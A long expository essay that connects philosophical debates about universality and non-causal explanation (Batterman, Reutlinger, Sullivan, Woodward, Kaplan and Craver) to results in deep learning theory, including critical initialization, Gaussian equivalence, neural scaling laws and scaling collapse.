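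In *Why Is There Universal Macro-Behavior?*, Reutlinger accepts Batterman's conclusion that universality explanations are non-causal but rejects his premise that a causal explanation must include all the details. An economist can explain why the price of a commodity rose by citing causes, without describing each buyer's psychology. Batterman's premise fits Railton's ideal text, but not Strevens's explanation of why a steel rod collapsed, which cites the load that caused the collapse and omits the atoms. Batterman could insist that only a fully detailed account counts as causal, but Reutlinger points out that the dispute would then be about how to use the word "causal".

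Reutlinger still thinks causal accounts struggle with the pattern question, which he calls the inter-systems challenge. Strevens can tell an ecologist which details to ignore in one population of foxes and rabbits, but it is less obvious that his method can explain why two different fluids behave alike.

### Mathematical steps

Reutlinger's own argument builds on an example from Lange. A father can't share 23 strawberries equally among three children without cutting any, because 23 isn't divisible by 3. His wish to share them caused him to try, but we take that for granted when we ask why he failed. Reutlinger counts an explanation as non-causal if it contains at least one non-causal element that ensures its success, and here that element is a fact about numbers.

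Renormalization begins with the Hamiltonian, a formula for a system's energy that describes how its parts interact. Reutlinger accepts that the Hamiltonian contains causal information, but he thinks we take that information for granted when we ask why two systems share a critical exponent. We answer by repeatedly coarsening their Hamiltonians and finding that they move to the same fixed point, and he argues that neither operation represents a causal relation. When we replace 81 spins with nine blocks, for example, the Hamiltonians for the spins and the blocks describe the same magnet, and the first isn't an event that happens before the second. Since these mathematical operations make the explanation succeed, he concludes that it is non-causal.

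Lange's example relies on a fact that could not have been otherwise, whereas renormalization applies to a material only under certain physical conditions. Reutlinger thinks this difference doesn't matter, as long as the mathematics doesn't explain by referring to causes.

But the same reasoning seems to apply to ordinary physics. Cancelling the mass in a pendulum's equation isn't an event either, yet most people would say the equation describes how gravity makes the pendulum swing. Reutlinger allows that causal explanations can use mathematics, as when we calculate a billiard ball's velocity from Newton's laws. He therefore needs a reason to treat the blocking of spins differently from such calculations.

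### Do coarser descriptions still describe causes?

Sullivan argues in *Universality Caused* that Reutlinger has not given a non-causal explanation. She first tightens his definition. To explain why all ravens are black, we need a genetic story and the premise that all ravens have some property. That premise isn't causal information, but the explanation fails without it, so Reutlinger's definition could wrongly count the explanation as non-causal. Sullivan therefore requires the non-causal element to be the primary reason the explanation succeeds. The billiard-ball calculation might still qualify as non-causal, so she also requires that the element have no "causal-tether", which means roughly that it has lost its connection to the physical causes.

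She argues that renormalization keeps this connection. Reutlinger grants that the first formula describes causes, and each coarser formula describes the same system's interactions on a larger scale. The step from one formula to the next isn't an event, but neither is the step from a description of every gas molecule in a glass container to the ideal gas law. We can still use that law to explain causally why the container broke.

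Sullivan also thinks a causal explanation can cover several different systems. Golden moles and marsupial moles are not closely related, but both lack sight and have similar fur and claws. Biologists can explain the likeness by causes the two share, such as a similar habitat, without giving the history of either population. Her example from physics is a helium balloon that drifts towards the front of an aeroplane during take-off. Air pressure is higher at the back of the cabin because the air has to accelerate with the plane. If the plane's acceleration is a and the density of air is ρ, the pressure difference pushes a balloon of volume V forward with a force ρVa. Ignoring drag and the air it has to push aside, a balloon of total mass M accelerates at ρVa/M, which is more than a whenever the balloon weighs less than the air it displaces. This explains the balloon's motion by a push, whether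 it contains helium or hydrogen.

This is a good answer to the claim that explanations across systems can't be causal. But Sullivan aims only to shift the burden of proof, and one of her tests suggests that universality explanations are not all of the same kind. She notes that the strawberry explanation would still hold if the laws of physics changed, but the explanation of critical phenomena would not. By this test, an explanation based on the central limit theorem is like the strawberry explanation, because sums of independent coin tosses would approach a bell curve under any laws.

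The test gives a mixed answer for magnets. Under different laws, the atoms in a magnet might interact over long distances, and the usual calculation wouldn't apply to them. But the calculation's result would still hold for any three-dimensional grid of up-or-down spins with short-range interactions, as long as a state's probability still fell with its energy in the same way. The explanation therefore combines a physical claim, that certain materials have these features, with a mathematical claim, that anything with these features has the same β. Sullivan's argument is strongest for the physical claim and Reutlinger's for the mathematical one. Deciding between them requires saying which claim is the primary reason the explanation succeeds, and Sullivan admits that she leaves the notion of a primary reason imprecise.

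### Fixing some variables and changing others

*Explanatory autonomy* (Woodward 2018) explains more exactly what it means for details not to matter. Woodward defends interventionism, the view that X causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y. An intervention is, roughly, an outside change to X that can affect Y only through X.

In one of his examples, a pigeon pecks at red targets. Changing a target from blue to scarlet makes the pigeon peck, so the exact shade can make a difference. But changing a red target from scarlet to crimson makes no difference. The exact shade is irrelevant conditional on whether the target is red.

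More generally, Woodward calls the variables Y irrelevant to a behaviour E conditional on the variables X if interventions on X can change E and so can interventions on Y, but no intervention on Y changes E while X is held fixed. Replacing a rod's steel with pine changes its buckling load, but replacing the steel with an equally stiff alloy doesn't. The material is therefore irrelevant to the buckling load conditional on stiffness, length and cross-section. The material may still be relevant to the rod's weight.

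Woodward lists universality among his examples, but it fits the definition only if we choose the variables carefully. The definition requires that interventions on Y can change E. The strength of the interaction in an Ising magnet fails this condition because it never affects β. The magnet's microscopic make-up as a whole meets the condition, because changing an Ising magnet into a Heisenberg magnet changes β. If we hold fixed the dimension, the symmetry of the order parameter and the short range of the interactions, further changes to the make-up don't affect β, though they can change the critical temperature. In a footnote, Woodward considers dropping the condition, which would let the definition cover details that never affect E.

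Conditional irrelevance requires more than different systems sharing a behaviour. If water and carbon dioxide have the same exponent, we know that two sets of molecular details lead to it. The details are conditionally irrelevant only if every set of details compatible with the same X would lead to that exponent.

Woodward allows weaker versions, in which the irrelevance holds for almost all values of Y or only within some range. For a gas at a given temperature, pressure and volume, nearly every arrangement of molecules leads to the same behaviour, but a few don't, such as one in which all the molecules are about to move into the same half of the container. Claims about neural networks will probably need such limits, since an architecture chosen at random might not learn at all.

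### What interventions leave unexplained

Because Woodward defines irrelevance through interventions, we could test for it by experiment, for example by buckling rods made of many alloys with the same stiffness. The tests would show that the other properties of the alloy don't matter, but we would still need Euler's derivation to see why.

Woodward relies on a mathematical claim of this kind himself. He writes that any theory of molecules with certain generic features leads, as a mathematical fact, to the ideal gas law. The law holds for real gases because the quantum mechanics that governs them has those features. He doesn't think the explanation gains anything from also covering imaginary gases, such as one in which little men push the molecules around in the right way. So his account also contains a physical claim and a mathematical one.

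Woodward doesn't have to deny that the mathematical claim is non-causal. In *Some Varieties of Non-Causal Explanation* (2018), he considers loosening his account so that an explanation must still show what would have been different under other conditions, but need not describe interventions. Saatsi and Pexton (2013), in *Reassessing Woodward's account of explanation*, argue for a similar change, using Kleiber's law. Under this law, an animal's energy use grows as the 3/4 power of its mass, so an animal 10,000 times heavier uses about 1,000 times as much energy. One explanation, which biologists dispute, derives the power from the branching network of vessels that supplies the body. On this explanation, the power in d dimensions is d/(d + 1), so it would be 2/3 for a flat animal. The explanation shows how the power depends on the number of dimensions, but nobody could intervene on an animal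 to change that number.

Experimenters can sometimes control a system's dimension, for example by growing a magnet as a thin film, which makes it nearly two-dimensional. Whether a feature counts as causal on Woodward's account may therefore depend on the system as well as the feature.

Some philosophers hold that abstract explanations work differently from causal ones, by showing what a behaviour does not depend on. Jansson and Saatsi (2016) oppose this view in *Explanatory Abstractions*. Critical phenomena support their position, because the same renormalization calculation shows both that the critical exponent β depends on dimension and symmetry and that it doesn't depend on the other details. The non-causal part of a universality explanation is the derivation that connects these features to the behaviour. Whether that makes the whole explanation non-causal seems to be mostly a question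 of classification.

### Non-causal explanations can be reductive

Reutlinger thinks a theory of a system's parts can give a non-causal explanation. He argues elsewhere that renormalization explanations are reductive, because they start from the interactions among those parts.

An opponent could reply that the explanation needs fixed points, which describe infinite systems. Saatsi and Reutlinger (2017), in *Taking Reductionism to the Limit*, grant for the sake of argument that fixed points are indispensable. But they hold that renormalization explains the shared exponents by showing how they depend on features such as the number of dimensions. On this view, fixed points are tools for working out that dependence, so relying on them doesn't commit us to anything in a real fluid beyond its atoms.

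Even if a theory of the parts is enough in principle, it may not yet explain anything. Woodward gives the example of Richard Feynman, who helped to create quantum electrodynamics, the theory that governs the electrons in a superconductor. But in the mid-1950s Feynman said that he didn't understand why superconductivity occurs. In Woodward's view, an explanation has to show what the behaviour depends on, as the later theory of Bardeen, Cooper and Schrieffer did. Similarly, a researcher who can record every weight of a network may still not know what its behaviour depends on.

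### The mechanists' demand

Besides Strevens's and Woodward's accounts, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* covers a third kind of causal account, which focuses on mechanisms. David Kaplan and Carl Craver apply it to neuroscience. They hold that a model explains only if its variables correspond to the parts, activities or organization of the mechanism that produces the behaviour, and the mathematical relations between the variables correspond to causal relations between those parts. They don't require the model to include every detail of the mechanism.

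In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published equations for the electrical pulse, or spike, that travels along a nerve fibre of the squid. The equations reproduced the spike well, but Hodgkin and Huxley said they had not explained it, and Craver uses their caution to support the mechanists' view. One equation makes the flow of potassium proportional to the fourth power of a variable, n. Hodgkin and Huxley chose the fourth power because it fitted their data. Biologists later found that the channel that lets potassium through has four similar parts, which matched the fourth power. On Kaplan and Craver's view, the discovery made the equations more explanatory without changing any of their predictions.

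Ross (2014), in *Dynamical Models and Explanation in Neuroscience*, argues that a different model of neurons explains without fitting into the mechanist framework, and that Batterman's account of minimal models describes it well. The model covers class I neurons, which start firing very slowly when the input current just exceeds a threshold, then speed up as the current rises. These neurons can have quite different ion channels. The mathematicians Bard Ermentrout and Nancy Kopell showed that detailed models of them all reduce near the threshold to one simple equation, called the canonical model. It can be written as dx/dt = a(I − I₀) + bx², where I is the current, I₀ is the threshold, and a and b are positive constants that differ between neurons. A spike occurs each time x runs from −∞ to ∞, which takes π/√(ab(I − I₀)). The firing rate is therefore √(ab(I − I₀))/π, so quadrupling the excess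 current doubles the rate in every class I neuron. The ion channels affect only a, b and I₀. The variable x combines the voltage with the states of several channels, so it doesn't correspond to any one part of the cell.

A mechanist can reply that the channels determine whether a neuron belongs to class I. In a well-known model of crustacean nerve fibres, a particular potassium current makes the neuron class I, and without that current the firing starts abruptly at a high rate. This is a good explanation of why that neuron is in the class, but it doesn't explain why neurons with other channels follow the same square-root rule. The canonical model explains that shared behaviour, as Euler's derivation does for steel and pine.

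Chirimuuta (2014), in *Minimal models and canonical neural computations*, defends computational explanation against Kaplan's requirement. Her cases include contrast normalization, in which a cell in the visual cortex divides its response by the activity of its neighbours. In a common formula, the cell's response to a striped pattern, as a share of its maximum, is c²/(σ² + c² + m²), where c is the pattern's contrast, m is the contrast of any overlapping pattern and σ is a constant. If σ is 10%, a pattern with 20% contrast produces 80% of the maximum response on its own, but only 29% when a pattern with 30% contrast overlaps it. Neuroscientists have found similar computations in other systems, including the fruit fly's sense of smell, and different circuits may carry them out. Chirimuuta explains such computations by the efficient use of information. A neuron has a limited range of firing rates,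 and dividing by the surrounding activity lets it use that range to signal informative differences. This explanation doesn't depend on how the circuit performs the division.

A mechanist could say that the formula only describes what the cells do, and that efficiency explains why evolution or development favoured such circuits, which would be a causal explanation. Brun, in *How do Computational Models in the Cognitive and Brain Sciences Explain?*, compares the mechanists' proposals with accounts including Ross's and Chirimuuta's, and concludes that many accounts of computational explanation, though not all, can meet the same criteria as causal explanation.

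Chirimuuta's case is closer to convergent evolution than to renormalization, whereas Ross's case includes a calculation in which the differences between neurons drop out.

### One invented result

Suppose engineers find that the test error of image classifiers depends on the amount of training data but not on architecture. Convolutional networks and transformers trained on n photographs both have an error of n^(−1/4), which is 10% for 10,000 photographs and 5% for 160,000. Architecture affects the error only if the engineers stop training before the error stops falling. Suppose also that a theorist later derives this rule from a description of training, and that the terms for architecture in the derivation shrink towards zero as n grows. None of the philosophers has discussed this example, but we can extend their arguments to it.

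| Account | Experiments alone | Experiments and derivation |
|---|---|---|
| Batterman | A pattern that needs explaining | A non-causal explanation |
| Reutlinger | A pattern that needs explaining | A non-causal explanation that may still be reductive |
| Sullivan | A causal explanation, if the experiments identify shared causes | A causal explanation, if the terms still describe training |
| Woodward | A causal explanation in which architecture is conditionally irrelevant | The same, with a mathematical reason for the irrelevance |
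| Kaplan and Craver | A description of a regularity | An explanation only if the terms correspond to parts of the mechanism |

Woodward can call the experiments explanatory because the engineers can intervene on the data. Adding photographs lowers the error, and we can use the rule to calculate by how much. The architecture is only conditionally irrelevant, because it matters when training stops early. Kaplan and Craver would want to know what the extra photographs change inside a network. Researchers who look for circuits in trained networks are trying to find the kind of parts Kaplan and Craver have in mind.

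Ross would probably accept the derivation, since it resembles the canonical model. Chirimuuta might look for an explanation in the task. If n^(−1/4) were the lowest error that any method could reach with n photographs, all good networks would have the same error because they had reached that limit, whether or not the terms for their architectures vanished.

Reutlinger and Sullivan would disagree about what to call the derivation, but they would expect the same results from a new network. Having the derivation matters more in practice than what we call it. Suppose the derivation requires that every part of the photograph can influence the output. We would then expect the rule to fail for a network that sees only the top half of each picture. The engineers couldn't have learned about that requirement from their experiments if every architecture they tried met it.

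## For which learning systems has it been proved that details do not matter?

We made up the n^(−1/4) rule for image classifiers, but theorists have derived results of this kind for some simpler systems. These include deep networks before training and networks in which training changes only the last layer.

### Signal size in an untrained network

In *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021), Roberts, Yaida and Hanin study how a signal changes as it passes through many layers of random weights. In each layer, weighted sums enter the activation function, which is the network's nonlinear step. If the average square of these sums changes too quickly from layer to layer, the deep layers produce outputs that are enormous, close to zero or nearly the same for every input.

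Suppose each layer has N units, and we draw every weight independently with mean zero and variance C_W/N. When N is very large, the sums z in a layer follow a bell curve with variance K, and the sums in the next layer have variance C_W·E[σ(z)²]. The book also allows a random constant in each sum, but it must be zero at the critical settings described below.

The activation function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1. For small z, tanh z is about z − z³/3, so its square is about z² − (2/3)z⁴. The average of z² is K and the average of z⁴ is 3K², so one layer turns K into about C_W(K − 2K²). If C_W is 0.9, less than 0.003% of K remains after 100 layers. If C_W is 1.1, K quickly settles at the same small value for every input. At the critical value, C_W = 1, K changes much more slowly.

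At the critical value, each layer replaces K with K(1 − 2K). The reciprocal of K(1 − 2K) is about 1/K + 2, so 1/K grows by about 2 per layer, and K is close to 1/(2l) after l layers. If σ is the sine function, the average of σ(z)² is (1 − e^(−2K))/2, or about K − K², so 1/K grows by about 1 per layer, and K is close to 1/l. ReLU, the function that replaces negative values with zero, halves the average square, so its critical C_W is 2 and K keeps the value it had in the first layer.

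| Activation function | Critical C_W | K after one more layer | K after l layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| tanh | 1 | K − 2K² | about 1/(2l) |
| sine | 1 | K − K² | about 1/l |
| ReLU | 2 | K | unchanged |

*The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* puts tanh and sine in one class because K falls towards zero as a power of depth for both. ReLU belongs to another class. SWISH and GELU, smooth relatives of ReLU, belong to a third, in which K approaches a nonzero value. Tanh and sine have the same power but different coefficients, much as fluids share a critical exponent but have different scale factors.

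The rest of the function stops mattering because the sums shrink with depth. After 100 layers of tanh, a typical sum is about 0.07, and near zero tanh is almost a straight line with a slight bend. For any smooth function with σ(−z) = −σ(z) that is about z − cz³ near zero, one layer turns K into about K − 6cK², so at large depth l, K is close to 1/(6cl) as long as c is positive. The prefactor depends on c, and the later terms of the series change K by a fraction that shrinks with depth. The initial size of the signal also stops mattering. If two tanh networks start with K at 1 and at 0.1, their values of K differ by less than 1% after 1,000 layers.

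Functions that look similar can be in different classes. The hyperbolic sine, sinh, has the same slope as sine at zero but bends the other way, so c is negative and K grows. A signal that starts at K = 0.01 blows up after roughly 100 layers. If c is exactly zero, as in z − z⁵, K becomes K − 30K³ and falls as 1/√(60l), a different power of l.

The classes also differ in how well they keep inputs apart. In a tanh or sine network, the signals from two inputs at right angles stay at right angles at any depth. In a critical ReLU network, the angle θ between two signals shrinks by about θ²/(3π) per layer, so it is close to 3π/l after l layers. The signals from two inputs at right angles are only about 5° apart after 100 layers, though their sizes haven't changed.

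These results assume independent random weights, fully connected layers, a critical C_W and a width that goes to infinity before the depth does. The last condition matters because finite-width corrections grow with the ratio of depth to width, so the classes describe networks much wider than they are deep. The results also don't apply to trained networks, because training makes the weights dependent. They can help an engineer choose starting weights for a deep network, but they don't explain why two trained networks make the same number of errors.

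### Replacing features with Gaussian noise

Gaussian universality can hold even when some of the weights are trained. In a random-features model, the first layer keeps its random weights. For an input x made of d numbers, feature j is σ(wⱼ·x), where wⱼ is a random vector of length 1. The output is a sum of p such features with weights θⱼ. Training chooses the θⱼ that minimize the average loss on n examples plus a penalty (λ/2)Σθⱼ².

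Gaussian universality is the claim that replacing the features with Gaussian random numbers that have the same means and covariances leaves the training and test errors unchanged in the limit. Wen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When does Gaussian equivalence fail and how to fix it*, credit proofs of it to Hu and Lu and to Montanari and Saeed. For random features, the proofs assume that the inputs are Gaussian and that the label depends on a weighted sum of the input's entries, possibly with noise. They also assume that the number of training examples n, the number of features p and the input dimension d grow in proportion.

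Under these conditions, the activation function affects the errors only through a few numbers, or two if its average is zero. The first, μ₁ = E[σ(z)z], where z now has variance 1, measures the linear part of the function. The second, the square root of E[σ(z)²] − μ₁², measures the size of the remainder. For sine, these are about 0.607 and 0.254.

The error function, erf, is a smooth step that rises from −1 to 1 and stays there, whereas sine goes up and down forever. Yet 0.837·erf(1.53z) has the same two numbers as sin z, to within rounding, so in the limit a model should have the same errors with either function. The two functions can still differ in other behaviour. In a deep random network with C_W set to its critical value for each function, the signal would be about 4.7 times smaller with this erf function than with sine.

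The universality comes from the central limit theorem. The loss depends on the features only through the model's output, which is a sum of p terms. If no single weight dominates, this sum is approximately Gaussian, whatever the distributions of the individual features. To prove universality, Hu and Lu replace the features of one training example at a time with Gaussian ones. If each of the n replacements changes the minimum loss by much less than 1/n, the total change is very small.

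The difficult step is to show that training doesn't put most of the weight on a few features. Montanari and Saeed, in *Universality of empirical risk minimization* (2022), define a "domain of Gaussianity", a set of weights for which the weighted sum of the features is close enough to a bell curve. For random features, the largest weight divided by the length of the weight vector must be no more than about p^(−α) for some positive α, where p is the number of features. With 10,000 equal weights the ratio is 0.01, which is p^(−1/2). If only one weight is nonzero, the ratio is 1, and the output's distribution has the same shape as that one feature's.

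Montanari and Saeed tested their result in simulations, where the results for Gaussian features closely matched those for the original features. The match held even where training and test errors were far apart, so it didn't come just from having enough data for the two errors to converge. Their theorem also covers neural tangent features, which are the derivatives of a network's output with respect to its weights. A linear model on these features describes networks in the lazy regime, where training barely changes the individual units. *Deterministic equivalent and error universality of deep random features learning* (2023) extends the result for random features to several random layers, though training still changes only the last layer. None of these theorems covers a network whose inner layers learn new features.

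### When the label depends on one direction

Wen and colleagues show that Gaussian universality can fail even for the random-features model if n and p grow in proportion to d² instead of d. In one simulation with ReLU features, d = 50 and 1,250 training examples, they compared two kinds of label. One was a cubic polynomial of a single weighted sum of the inputs. The other was a random cubic polynomial that spread its weight over all the products of two or three inputs. The Gaussian version of the model predicts the same errors for both.

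The prediction was right for the random polynomial. For the label that depended on one direction, it was right only when both training and testing used the squared error. It failed when training used the hinge loss, which penalizes answers that are on the wrong side of a boundary or too close to it. It also failed when the test counted misclassifications.

We can see why in a simpler case they work out, where the features are all the products xᵢxⱼ. Suppose the label depends on u·x, the input's component along one direction u. The trained model's output then includes a multiple of (G² − 1)/√2, where G = u·x follows a standard bell curve. This term has mean 0 and variance 1, like a standard bell curve, but it is positive only when G is above 1 or below −1. That happens 32% of the time, whereas a bell curve is positive half the time. The term doesn't average out, however many inputs there are,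 because it comes from a single direction.

The mean squared error depends only on means, variances and covariances, so it is the same for both distributions. The number of wrong classifications can differ, because it depends on how often the output is above zero. So whether the details of the features matter depends on the error measure as well as the model.

Whether the details matter also depends on the limit we use. The simulation had 1,250 examples, which is both 25d and d²/2. We could treat it as part of a sequence in which the number of examples n grows like d or one in which n grows like d², and the finite model alone doesn't determine which. The d² limit describes the simulation better when the label depends on one direction.

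Wen and colleagues repair the theory by keeping the directions the label depends on as they are and replacing only the rest with Gaussian numbers. With s such directions, this adds s(s + 1)/2 non-Gaussian terms. They prove that the repaired model gives the right training and test errors for many activation functions and losses. In binary classification, it also predicts a boundary made of two parallel planes, which the fully Gaussian model does not predict.

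The proof requires Gaussian inputs, a polynomial activation function whose linear part shrinks as d grows, and a smooth, convex loss. The simulation agrees with the theorem even though ReLU is not a polynomial and the hinge loss is not smooth, which suggests that the result holds without some of these conditions. The corrected theory preserves much of the universality, because we only have to track a few more quantities and most details of the features still don't matter.

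Data that fall into clusters cause a different problem. Suppose one of the inputs is +2 in half of the examples and −2 in the other half, plus standard bell-curve noise. Its variance is 5, and it is between −1 and 1 about 16% of the time. With a single bell curve of the same variance, it would be in that range about 35% of the time. Work from 2023, reviewed by Wen and colleagues, found that replacing clustered data with a single Gaussian gives the wrong error if the labels are related to the clusters or if the clusters have different spreads. Using one Gaussian per cluster helps, but a 2025 study found that this can also fail. In the model it examined, training with the squared error on the original data and on the Gaussian clusters gave statistically indistinguishable classifiers. But the error rate on new examples depended on whether they came from the original distribution or from the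 Gaussian clusters.

This matters for practical networks because photographs of cats and dogs plausibly form clusters, and a label often depends on a small part of the information in the input. Numerical studies have still found Gaussian predictions accurate for some real data and for features taken from trained networks, but we can't predict from these findings which new dataset or loss will be an exception.

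### Classes of architectures

Howard and colleagues propose extending the idea of a universality class to whole architectures. Two architectures would belong to one class if they move towards the same Gaussian fixed point and have the same perturbations around it. A convolutional network and a transformer might then be in one class, despite their quite different designs.

The proposal depends on what counts as the same fixed point. ReLU and tanh networks generally approach Gaussian processes with different kernels, where the kernel gives the covariance of the outputs for each pair of inputs. If two architectures must have the same kernel to be in the same class, nearly every architecture is in a class of its own. If they only have to approach some Gaussian process, almost all very wide random networks are in one class, and belonging to it tells us little. With the coin tosses, we could match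 the limits by rescaling a single number, the variance. For kernels, someone would have to say which changes count as rescaling.

Howard and colleagues' evidence doesn't resolve this. They simulate random-feature networks with ReLU and find that the kernel's error shrinks as N^(−1/2) and the excess kurtosis as 1/N, where N is the width. Any average or normalized sum of N independent terms with finite moments behaves this way, so tanh networks would give the same powers and the test couldn't distinguish them from ReLU networks. They use the formula β(g) = yg − ag² to illustrate how a perturbation of strength g grows or shrinks, but they don't calculate y or a for any architecture. They acknowledge that they haven't fully defined the coarse-graining step and that trained networks remain an open problem.

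Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026) want to use renormalization to study networks, but they are more cautious in *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*. They warn that "there is no fundamental reason" why neural networks must have this fixed-point structure. They also say it is unclear how close to a fixed point a network must be to belong to its universality class, or whether it would stay there if engineers changed the training settings or trained it for longer.

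Part of the difficulty is that networks have no obvious equivalent of distance. In a magnet, we average over neighbouring spins, but in a network we could average over layers, stretches of text or the least important patterns of activity, and each choice might give different universality classes. Greenspan and colleagues treat width as a setting that helps determine which regime a network is in, more like temperature than distance. This conflicts with Howard and colleagues' use of width to measure the approach to the Gaussian fixed point, although both groups accept that the infinite-width limit is a useful reference.

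The warning doesn't affect the results for random networks, because we can calculate their fixed points directly. For tanh, we know the step (adding a layer), the fixed point (K = 0) and the rate of approach, and we can check all three in a simulation. For a class of trained architectures, we would need an equally definite step that includes the effect of training.

Greenspan and colleagues also describe a goal that doesn't require a fixed point. They want to divide a network's internal activity into a part we keep and a part we ignore, and prove that changes in the ignored part can't alter a chosen behaviour by more than a stated amount. For example, if we could show that no change in the ignored activity moves the probability of a harmful answer by more than 0.1%, we could leave that activity out when we check for harmful answers. They expect such proofs to work first in toy models and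 under restricted conditions.

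## Do the learning curves of different networks follow one law?

For networks that train all their layers, most claims of similar behavior rest on measurements, many of them learning curves. When engineers add weights, training data or compute, the test loss usually falls along a smooth curve, and a neural scaling law is a formula for that curve. A common one is L = L₀ + ac^(−b), where c is the compute used in training, a and b are positive constants, and L₀ is the irreducible loss, which no amount of compute removes. Halving the loss above L₀ takes 1,024 times as much compute if b is 0.1 and 32 times as much if b is 0.2.

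When researchers say that two networks follow the same law, they may mean only that this formula fits both with different constants, or that the networks also share the exponent b, or both b and the prefactor a. If two networks share L₀ and b but not a, one always needs a fixed multiple of the other's compute to reach the same loss. With b = 0.1, a prefactor 10% higher requires 2.6 times as much compute. If the exponents differ, which network is better depends on the amount of compute. For example, a reducible loss (the part above L₀) of 2c^(−0.1) is lower than one of 4c^(−0.2) until c reaches 1,024, and higher after that.

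*Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (Tay, Dehghani and colleagues, 2022) compared ten designs, including transformers and networks that mix information without attention, and found that the best one can change with scale. Designs that differed only in their prefactors would keep the same order at every scale. Unless noise caused the changes, it must be that the designs differ in their exponents or irreducible losses, or that some of their curves are not power laws. *Implicit bias produces neural scaling laws in learning curves* (2025) plots the curves against the size of a network's weights, which grows during training. It reports the same set of laws across architectures and datasets, but with exponents that depend on the details.

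Simon and colleagues class neural scaling laws as simple empirical laws, alongside Hooke's law, and list universal phenomena separately. Hooke's law is a good comparison because almost every spring stretches in proportion to the force on it, but each has its own stiffness.

### Rescaling the curves of small and large networks

Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, studied the loss throughout training, not just at the end. They trained transformers with about 10 million to 80 million weights to predict either the next pixel in small greyscale pictures from CIFAR-5M, a set of six million generated images, or the next character in records of chess games. They also trained seven-layer networks without attention to imitate an artificial function made of waves.

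The same compute budget can train a large network briefly or a small one for longer. Qiu and colleagues estimated how many tokens (pixels or characters) a network of each size should train on to make the best use of its compute, and fitted this number as t* = (p/p₀)^γ, where p is the number of weights. They then plotted each run's reducible loss, divided by its value at the end of the run, against t/t*, the fraction of training completed. The division makes every curve end at the same point. The curves for different sizes then nearly coincide.

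This rescaling allows less adjustment than the 1977 plot of five fluids by Levelt Sengers and colleagues, which used two scale factors for each fluid. Here γ, p₀ and L₀ each have one value for a whole series of sizes, and the final loss is measured from each run, so nothing is adjusted for individual curves. Still, values of L₀ far from the fitted one spoiled the match on CIFAR-5M.

To measure how closely the learning curves match, Qiu and colleagues divide the standard deviation of the rescaled loss across network sizes and seeds by its mean. They compare this ratio, the collapse deviation, with the noise floor, the relative spread in reducible loss between seeds at a single size. With a constant learning rate, the two are about equal for most of training. If the learning rate falls to zero, the collapse deviation drops below the noise floor for up to the last half of training. They call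 this effect supercollapse.

Supercollapse arises because the rescaling divides each run's losses by its own final loss, while the noise floor uses losses without this correction. It doesn't mean that networks of different sizes are more alike than networks of the same size. If a run is 3% above the average at some point and still 3% above it at the end, that 3% is part of the noise floor but cancels out of the rescaled curve. Qiu and colleagues give this explanation. A falling learning rate adds less and less noise, so a run's deviation from the average late in training changes little before the end.

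The match is also easy to break. For the networks without attention, using one learning rate at every width instead of the maximal-update rule broke it, even at small sizes where the final losses were almost identical. For chess, raising γ from the estimated 1.02 to 1.2 also broke it. With the higher value, a network eight times larger trains on about 12 times as many tokens, instead of about eight times as many. The final losses were only slightly worse, so a poor choice of settings can be easier to detect from the shape of the curve than from the final loss.

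### Why size cancels

The collapse follows from a particular kind of scaling law. Suppose the loss is L₀ + t^(−μ) + p^(−ν), where t is the number of tokens and p is the number of weights. Compute is proportional to tp. If we hold compute fixed and choose the size with the lowest loss, then μt^(−μ) = νp^(−ν), so the first term is always r = ν/μ times the second. After a fraction x of the training, the rescaled loss is (rx^(−μ) + 1)/(r + 1). The number of weights cancels, as the mass does in the pendulum's equation. If μ and ν are both 0.5, for example, every network has 1.5 times its final reducible loss when it is a quarter of the way through training.

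This formula fitted the CIFAR-5M curves well when the learning rate was constant, but it doesn't fit most curves with a changing learning rate. To explain why those curves collapse too, Qiu and colleagues used a model in which random noise in the training steps adds an amount to the loss proportional to the learning rate times the strength of the noise. They found that the ratio of noise strength to reducible loss depended on the fraction of training completed and hardly at all on network size. Changing the learning-rate schedule therefore multiplies the loss of networks of every size by about the same factor at the same stage of training. With one fitted constant, 0.21, they could predict the CIFAR-5M curves across several schedules, sizes and training lengths.

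The argument assumes the power laws, so it explains the collapse but not the scaling law. The two findings are also linked, since Qiu and colleagues prove that, for smooth loss curves, this kind of collapse is possible only if the best achievable reducible loss is a power of compute.

The collapse shows that size doesn't matter within one design trained on one kind of data. Qiu and colleagues say that different datasets, architectures and training algorithms lead to different curves, as we would expect from the formula, since the curve depends on μ and ν. Guggenheim's eight fluids were different substances, whereas the networks on one of these curves are more like samples of different sizes cut from the same magnet. Qiu and colleagues compare them to Ising grids of different sizes. The range of sizes is also modest. When they varied the depth of the chess transformers instead of the width,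 the curves shifted slightly, and they could not tell whether the shift would disappear in larger networks.

### A shared region of predictions

A loss curve doesn't show which inputs a network gets wrong, so Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2023), in *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold*, compared the networks' predictions. For each of the 50,000 training photographs in CIFAR-10, a network gives ten probabilities, one per class. Because these add up to one, nine numbers per photograph are enough to describe them, so the network at any moment is a point in a space of 450,000 dimensions. Untrained networks start near the point where every class has a probability of 10%, which Mao and colleagues call ignorance. A network that is certain and always correct is at the point they call truth.

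They trained 2,296 configurations, combining six networks with different optimizers, learning rates, batch sizes, regularization, data augmentation and seeds. They recorded each one about 70 times during training, which gave 151,407 points. To find the distance between two points, they multiplied the two points' probabilities for each class, added the square roots of these products and took minus the logarithm of the sum. They did this for each photograph and averaged the results. The distance between ignorance and truth is 1.15.

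Three coordinates accounted for 76% of the "stress", and fifty accounted for 98%. Stress measures how well the coordinates preserve the distances between points, and is similar to explained variance. In a smaller experiment on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, three coordinates accounted for 84%. The networks stayed close to a thin, curved region of a space with hundreds of thousands of dimensions.

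Networks can stay in the same region without following the same path. To compare paths, Mao and colleagues matched networks by their progress from ignorance towards truth instead of by training time. The paths grouped mainly by architecture, with convolutional networks in one group and fully connected networks and vision transformers (transformers that classify images) in another. Within each group, networks at the same progress were about 0.1 apart on average. The optimizer and batch size mattered less than architecture, and the seed mattered very little. A network's size affected how fast it moved more than which path it took. A convolutional network with residual connections and 43.9 million weights took nearly the same path as one with 0.3 million, but got further along it in the same number of steps.

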